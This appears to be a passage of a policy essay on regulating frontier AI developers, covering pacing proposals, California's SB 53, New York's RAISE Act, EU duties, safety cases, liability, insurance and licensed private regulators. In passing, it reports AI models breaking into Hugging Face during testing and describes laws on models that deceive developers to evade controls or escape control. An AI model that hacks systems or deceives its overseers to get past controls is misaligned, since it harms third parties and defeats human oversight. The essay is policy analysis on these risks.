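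The request is modest. The signers didn't ask any company to slow down now. They didn't name the tools they wanted, set a deadline, or specify what should trigger a slowdown. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause but wanted to be able to have one. This vagueness probably helped collect signatures from four rival companies. Still, the request fits the problem in the game, because without a way to verify a slowdown, no company would know whether the others had slowed down.

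The US government had already shown that it could hold back a model. Nolan reports that in the two months before the statement, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and government officials' concerns delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. But the administration was acting case by case, with few published rules, so companies could not be sure that their rivals would face the same limits.

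### Lock-in, doom and the accelerator

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, took the other side and argued in The Wall Street Journal against restricting superintelligence "to a few institutions", Semafor reports. Fortune (2026) quotes an August essay in which he warned that if rival labs lead, power will shift from individuals to large institutions. Meta was about to let people download two of its models. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) adds that an independent board would approve the company's safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them.

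Concentrated power is a danger, and someone who trusts neither governments nor AI companies has good reason to want the technology spread widely. But the statement's signers asked for a way to control the speed of development, not for a limit on who may use AI, and a model released for download cannot be withdrawn. Zuckerberg's policy proposals would also help Meta. Platformer notes that he wants legal protection for training on the outputs of stronger models, which would let Meta benefit from its rivals' work. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's Amodei both have company interests at stake, but that doesn't make either of them wrong.

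Those interests lead to a second objection, that the leading developers want to slow the race because they're winning it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slowdown. Amodei's September essay gives this suspicion some support, since he presents coordinated pacing as a way to do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

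Whether pacing would protect the leaders depends on how a government designed it. If every developer had to slow down by the same proportion, or pay for an expensive license, the leading companies would stay ahead. A ceiling on the capability of the most advanced models would let competitors catch up, because everyone below it could keep improving. A leader would therefore give up more by supporting a ceiling than by supporting a license. The best downloadable models trail the leaders in hacking ability by only months, so a year under such a ceiling could erase the leaders' advantage in that area.

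In *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) makes a simpler complaint, that most of the people who sign these statements go back to work the next day and build more powerful AI. He writes that they seem to be begging the world to make them brake while pressing the accelerator as hard as they can. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon when Coxon resigned over the danger, but stayed at the company. Zuckerberg made a similar point in a passage quoted in *Why I don’t trust Mark Zuckerberg and his “AI future for everyone”*, saying he didn't understand why people who expect AI to eliminate most jobs would rush to build it.

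The game provides part of an answer. A developer who expects the race to continue anyway can want a rule against racing and race until there is one without being inconsistent, much as a driver can support a lower speed limit while keeping up with traffic. But this argument only justifies going as fast as the competition requires. It also assumes that the others wouldn't slow down if one company left, which is less obvious for a leader than for a small follower.

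### Does asking for a law discharge the duty?

A developer that can't solve a problem alone has a duty to seek help, and that includes calling for regulation. Developers also have to do more than that, because the danger continues while legislators decide. In the game, two companies that publicly ask for a penalty but keep going fast each get 2, the same as if they had said nothing.

Developers can do much of the remaining work without anyone else's cooperation. Anthropic didn't need a treaty to run its biological filters on contractors' conversations, and OpenAI didn't need one to test dangerous models in a more secure environment. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, signed the statement but said he'd like companies to start designing ways to coordinate "even before the [US government] gets involved". Altman said the break-in had forced OpenAI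 to pause its model training, so companies can stop at least briefly when they're frightened enough.

A company's actions on specific bills are better evidence of its position than its support for regulation in general. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said in November that he used to favor narrow technical rules, but companies had blocked them for years. *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he now wants an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink, replied that enforcing a pause would require a surveillance state. If Hendrycks is right that companies blocked narrower rules, they helped create the demand for the blunter ones they now fear. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024. In 2026 it endorsed "Pacing the Frontier" while its president was among the largest donors to a political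 network that wants light regulation. He was spending his own money, but a legislator could still reasonably wonder which message to believe.

Amodei has gone further than most. His September plan called for evaluators inside every frontier company, then coordination among companies in democratic countries, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and he called on governments to require it of other frontier developers. In November he proposed legislation that would add required risk assessments, audits, and speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and said the company had taken first steps toward following it voluntarily. A company that asks for regulation in good faith should accept some of the burdens before its competitors have to, as Anthropic did.

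He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. As things stand, Anthropic alone would decide whether it had reached that point. METR's staff might see the evidence and could publish a warning, but they couldn't make the company act. The 2023 policy at least tied the decision to particular test results and safeguards, but Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026.

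## Laws that hold developers to publicly set duties

A law can turn a company's promise into a duty that someone else enforces. The arrangements below all leave most of the safety work to developers, who have the models and the engineers. They differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable, who checks the work, and who pays when it fails.

### Disclosure laws in three states

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a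 weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control.

Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the company sets its danger thresholds, uses outside assessors, and manages the risks of models it uses internally. The company also publishes a summary of its risk assessments with each new model.

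SB 53 doesn't set the risk thresholds or specify how strong the safeguards must be, so the company still decides how much risk is acceptable. It can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, and it didn't forbid that change.

Under SB 53, California depends on developers for most of its information. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that the state judged an AI system's break-in at the company Hugging Face to be below the reporting threshold. Three of the law's four kinds of incident require a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The fourth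 covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law can therefore exclude close calls of the kind that the aviation industry learns from.

OpenAI then asked for a stricter law, although it had lobbied against SB 53 the year before. According to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the company wanted California to require companies to monitor models for such behavior during training and testing.

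Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and 0.002% for one with revenue of $50 billion, so the fine works mainly by embarrassing the company.

An early dispute showed that the law may be hard to enforce, because companies write their own rules and can benefit from vague wording. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also act independently for long periods, and admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

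New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It is much like SB 53, but developers will have 72 hours to report an incident and will pay for their own oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that the state's financial regulator will have broad power to write rules. By contrast, early drafts of California's law would have let the attorney general update its definitions, but the final version leaves that to the legislature, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

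In 2026, Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year and give it all the materials it reasonably needs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) explains that the auditor reports on the company's compliance with the law and its internal controls. The state can read the full report, and the public gets a summary. The audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but an auditor could still find that the company had fully complied with a poor one.

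*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, defends disclosure because strict rules written now may be wrong, but waiting leaves people exposed. Disclosure gives legislators evidence for better rules later, which is a good reason to start with it, provided they act on what they learn. However, KPMG (2026) warns that the federal government could challenge or override some state AI laws.

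### Europe's duties and its code of practice

The European Union requires more of developers. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for older models.

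A code of practice published in July 2025 turns these duties into specific steps. Before release, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter gives the EU AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The company must consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it, so it must show in another way that it complies.

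Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

The code also treats a serious cybersecurity breach as a reportable incident even if nobody is hurt, so it fits a case like Hugging Face better than SB 53 does. It is less clear how far the Act applies to a model that isn't yet on the European market. The main weakness, which GovAI found, is that developers propose their own standard of acceptable risk and design most of the tests. The AI Office can reject their reasoning, but only if it has staff who can show what is wrong with it.

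### Approval before release

Under a licensing system, a developer would need permission before releasing a model, much as a manufacturer needs approval for a new airliner. Dario Amodei proposed this in June 2026. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test the most capable models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, and the government could block or reverse a release. OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block anything, and that most of the institutions it depends on don't exist yet.

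A developer could apply for approval with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use and setting. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The burden of proof is on the company. It has to show that it has looked for dangers, so the regulator doesn't have to think of every one in advance.

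*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments a developer might use to show that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. Once that stops being true, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model would behave well even without them. Both of these arguments are much harder to check. METR relied mostly on the first argument when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report, and a regulator that did the same would have to ask for a different one once the models improved.

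A regulator needs a limit on acceptable risk before it can judge a safety case, and nobody has set one for frontier AI. It also needs the unredacted evidence, access to the model, and experts who can try to break the safeguards. Suppose a developer shows that its filter catches 99% of dangerous requests. An attacker who can make 300 independent attempts would still have about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. The regulator would therefore need to know how quickly the company bans users who make such requests, whether they can open new accounts, and how much one successful request would help them.

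A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. An official review found that the people preparing its safety case had missed the danger because they assumed from the start that the plane was safe. AI developers will be tempted to make the same assumption about their systems, especially as a release date approaches.

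Approval before release would also come too late for some dangers. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing, so a license would have to cover training and internal use too. A government could use the power to block models to punish a company it dislikes, so that power needs published standards and a right of appeal. The United States had no such system when the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, an episode that Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) describes.

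### Liability and insurance

Legislators could instead let developers make their own decisions and hold them liable for the results. A victim suing for negligence has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm its product causes, no matter how careful the developer was.

The choice between negligence and strict liability matters most for the risk that remains after every reasonable precaution. Suppose a model would earn its developer $30 million but cause an expected $40 million of harm even with good safeguards. Under negligence, the developer owes nothing for that harm and releases the model. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $10 million and holds the model back. This is the better result for society if users would gain nothing beyond what they pay. But if they would gain another $50 million, strict liability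 would prevent a release that would leave society $40 million better off.

Strict liability also means courts don't have to decide what reasonable care is in a field where even experts disagree. But the victim must still show that the model caused the harm, which may be impossible in a case like the engineered pathogen.

Courts are already working out how existing law applies to AI. In May 2025, in a case against Character.AI and Google over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims go ahead and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The companies later settled. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in California over his conversations with ChatGPT. Both cases concern a product's effect on its own user, so they offer little guidance on whether a developer must pay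 when a user attacks a stranger.

California's SB 1119, signed in September 2026, lets children harmed by a companion chatbot, or their parents, sue over violations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that the state's other new AI and privacy laws leave enforcement to officials. SB 53 gives victims of a catastrophe no new right to sue but preserves their existing rights. The European Commission abandoned a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. But a revised directive on defective products, which applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026, makes producers of software, including AI, strictly liable for injuries and some property damage.

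Insurance could help by making careless developers pay more. Some insurers already cover ordinary failures, such as a chatbot that gives a business's customers wrong information. Others are withdrawing, and in January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage.

AI failures are hard to insure against because many customers use the same few models. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 0.1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If every business uses the same model and they all fail together, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a thousand, which few insurers could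 survive.

Since 1957, American law has required nuclear reactor operators to buy private insurance. A later amendment made all of them contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, the insurance and contributions now provide about $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any costs beyond that. A similar pool for AI would give each developer a reason to watch the others, but a disaster such as a severe epidemic could cost far more than $16 billion.

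The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed another answer in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. The company would pay for some of that risk while it still had money. The proposal depends on the dangerous practice causing a smaller accident first, and on judges being able to estimate how much worse the accident could have been.

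### Private regulators with a public license

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that governments license private companies to regulate AI. The government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. Each developer would have to hire a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve that outcome. The government would check the regulators and revoke the licenses of those that failed. Legislators would still decide how much risk is acceptable, while private regulators could pay for expertise that public agencies struggle to hire.

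California has adopted a much weaker version. An early draft of SB 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models, and a developer with a certified model would have been presumed careful in injury lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that legislators later removed this presumption. The final law requires a state agency to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but developers don't have to use one. The office of State Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary. A companion law creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

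A federal draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, is closer to the original idea. Licensed verifiers would examine each large developer twice a year and judge both whether its framework was adequate and whether the developer complied. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups have objected to audit requirements, partly because they consider the auditing profession "virtually non-existent". That is a reason to build the profession before relying on it, but people are unlikely to train as auditors if no one is required to hire them.

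A worse problem is that developers who can choose their regulators will prefer lenient ones. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many investments that later collapsed.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy for false audit reports at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution. Dangerous abilities in AI are harder to measure than pollution, but the same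 payment rules could apply. Anthropic's June proposal suggested government or pooled funding for evaluators, whereas Illinois lets developers hire their auditors directly.

### Who does which job

| Arrangement | Who decides acceptable risk | Who does the safety work | Who checks | Who pays for harm | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure (SB 53, RAISE) | Developer, in its framework | Developer | State officials, mostly from developers' reports | Whoever the courts hold liable, otherwise victims | A weak framework is legal |
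| Disclosure with audits (Illinois) | Developer | Developer | Auditor hired by the developer | Same | The auditor may only confirm that a weak framework was followed |
| EU duties | Developer proposes, and the AI Office can object | Developer | AI Office, relying on developers' tests | Same, with strict liability for some product harms | The AI Office may lack the evidence or staff to object |
| Approval before release | Regulator | Developer, which must prove its case | Regulator or its assessors | Depends on liability law | The regulator can't judge the case, or the harm comes before release |
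| Liability and insurance | Courts afterwards, and insurers through their terms | Developer | Courts and insurers | Developer and insurer, up to what they have | The loss is too large or its cause can't be proved |
| Licensed private regulators | Government | Developer | Private regulator, which the government checks | Depends on liability law | Regulators compete to be lenient |

These arrangements can make up for one another's weaknesses. A safety case is more trustworthy if whistleblowers can expose a false one, and a victim can prove negligence more easily if the law required the company to keep records. But compliance shouldn't be a complete defense in court, because developers would then lose a reason to do more than the rules require. The early draft of SB 813 came close to making it one.

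### Resilience instead of control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think policy should depend less on controlling developers. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organizations adopt new technology slowly. They see resilience, the ability of institutions to limit harm and recover from it, as the best general defense against AI's dangers.

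Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case is that a model often lacks the information to determine whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email might be marketing or a scam, and the difference may be in a link the model isn't given. Email filters and banks have more information, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Narayanan and Kapoor also opposed using licensing to limit powerful models to a few companies. They thought licensing would be hard to enforce as models became cheaper to build, and that relying on a few companies would make society more fragile. They did support transparency requirements and protection for whistleblowers, so their view is compatible with much of SB 53.

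Resilience has a great advantage in the pathogen case because it helps whichever model the attacker used. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines faster would help even against someone using a model downloaded from abroad, which no American or European regulator could withdraw. But these defenses take years to build and need funding. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when a model can cause harm before anyone adopts it, as happened at Hugging Face. Developers' precautions and public defenses guard against different failures, so a government that neglects one can't fully make up for it with the other.

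### Do these duties protect the largest companies?

Libertarians object that rules written for giant companies end up protecting them. In *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that people should generally be free to try new technologies without asking permission, and that the law should deal with serious harms as they appear. Darren Kimura, a chief executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, said of OpenAI's request for a stricter SB 53 that OpenAI could absorb the fixed costs of tighter security, but its competitors might not be able to.

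Europe's privacy law gives the objection some support. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, found that the law drove about a third of the apps in Google's store off the market and halved the number of new ones. Some of those apps may have been careless with people's data, but others were probably useful.

The objection is weak against SB 53, because companies with revenue of $500 million or less are exempt from most of its duties, and publishing a framework costs little compared with training a frontier model. It's much stronger against licensing, because a small company would have to wait for permission before it could sell anything. A regulator could reduce the problem by charging fees in proportion to revenue, funding tests publicly and setting deadlines for its own decisions.

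Exempting small companies can leave dangerous models unregulated, because low revenue doesn't make a developer's model safer. The California legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would address this better than one based on revenue, but a company might not know whether the law applied to it until it had built and tested the model.
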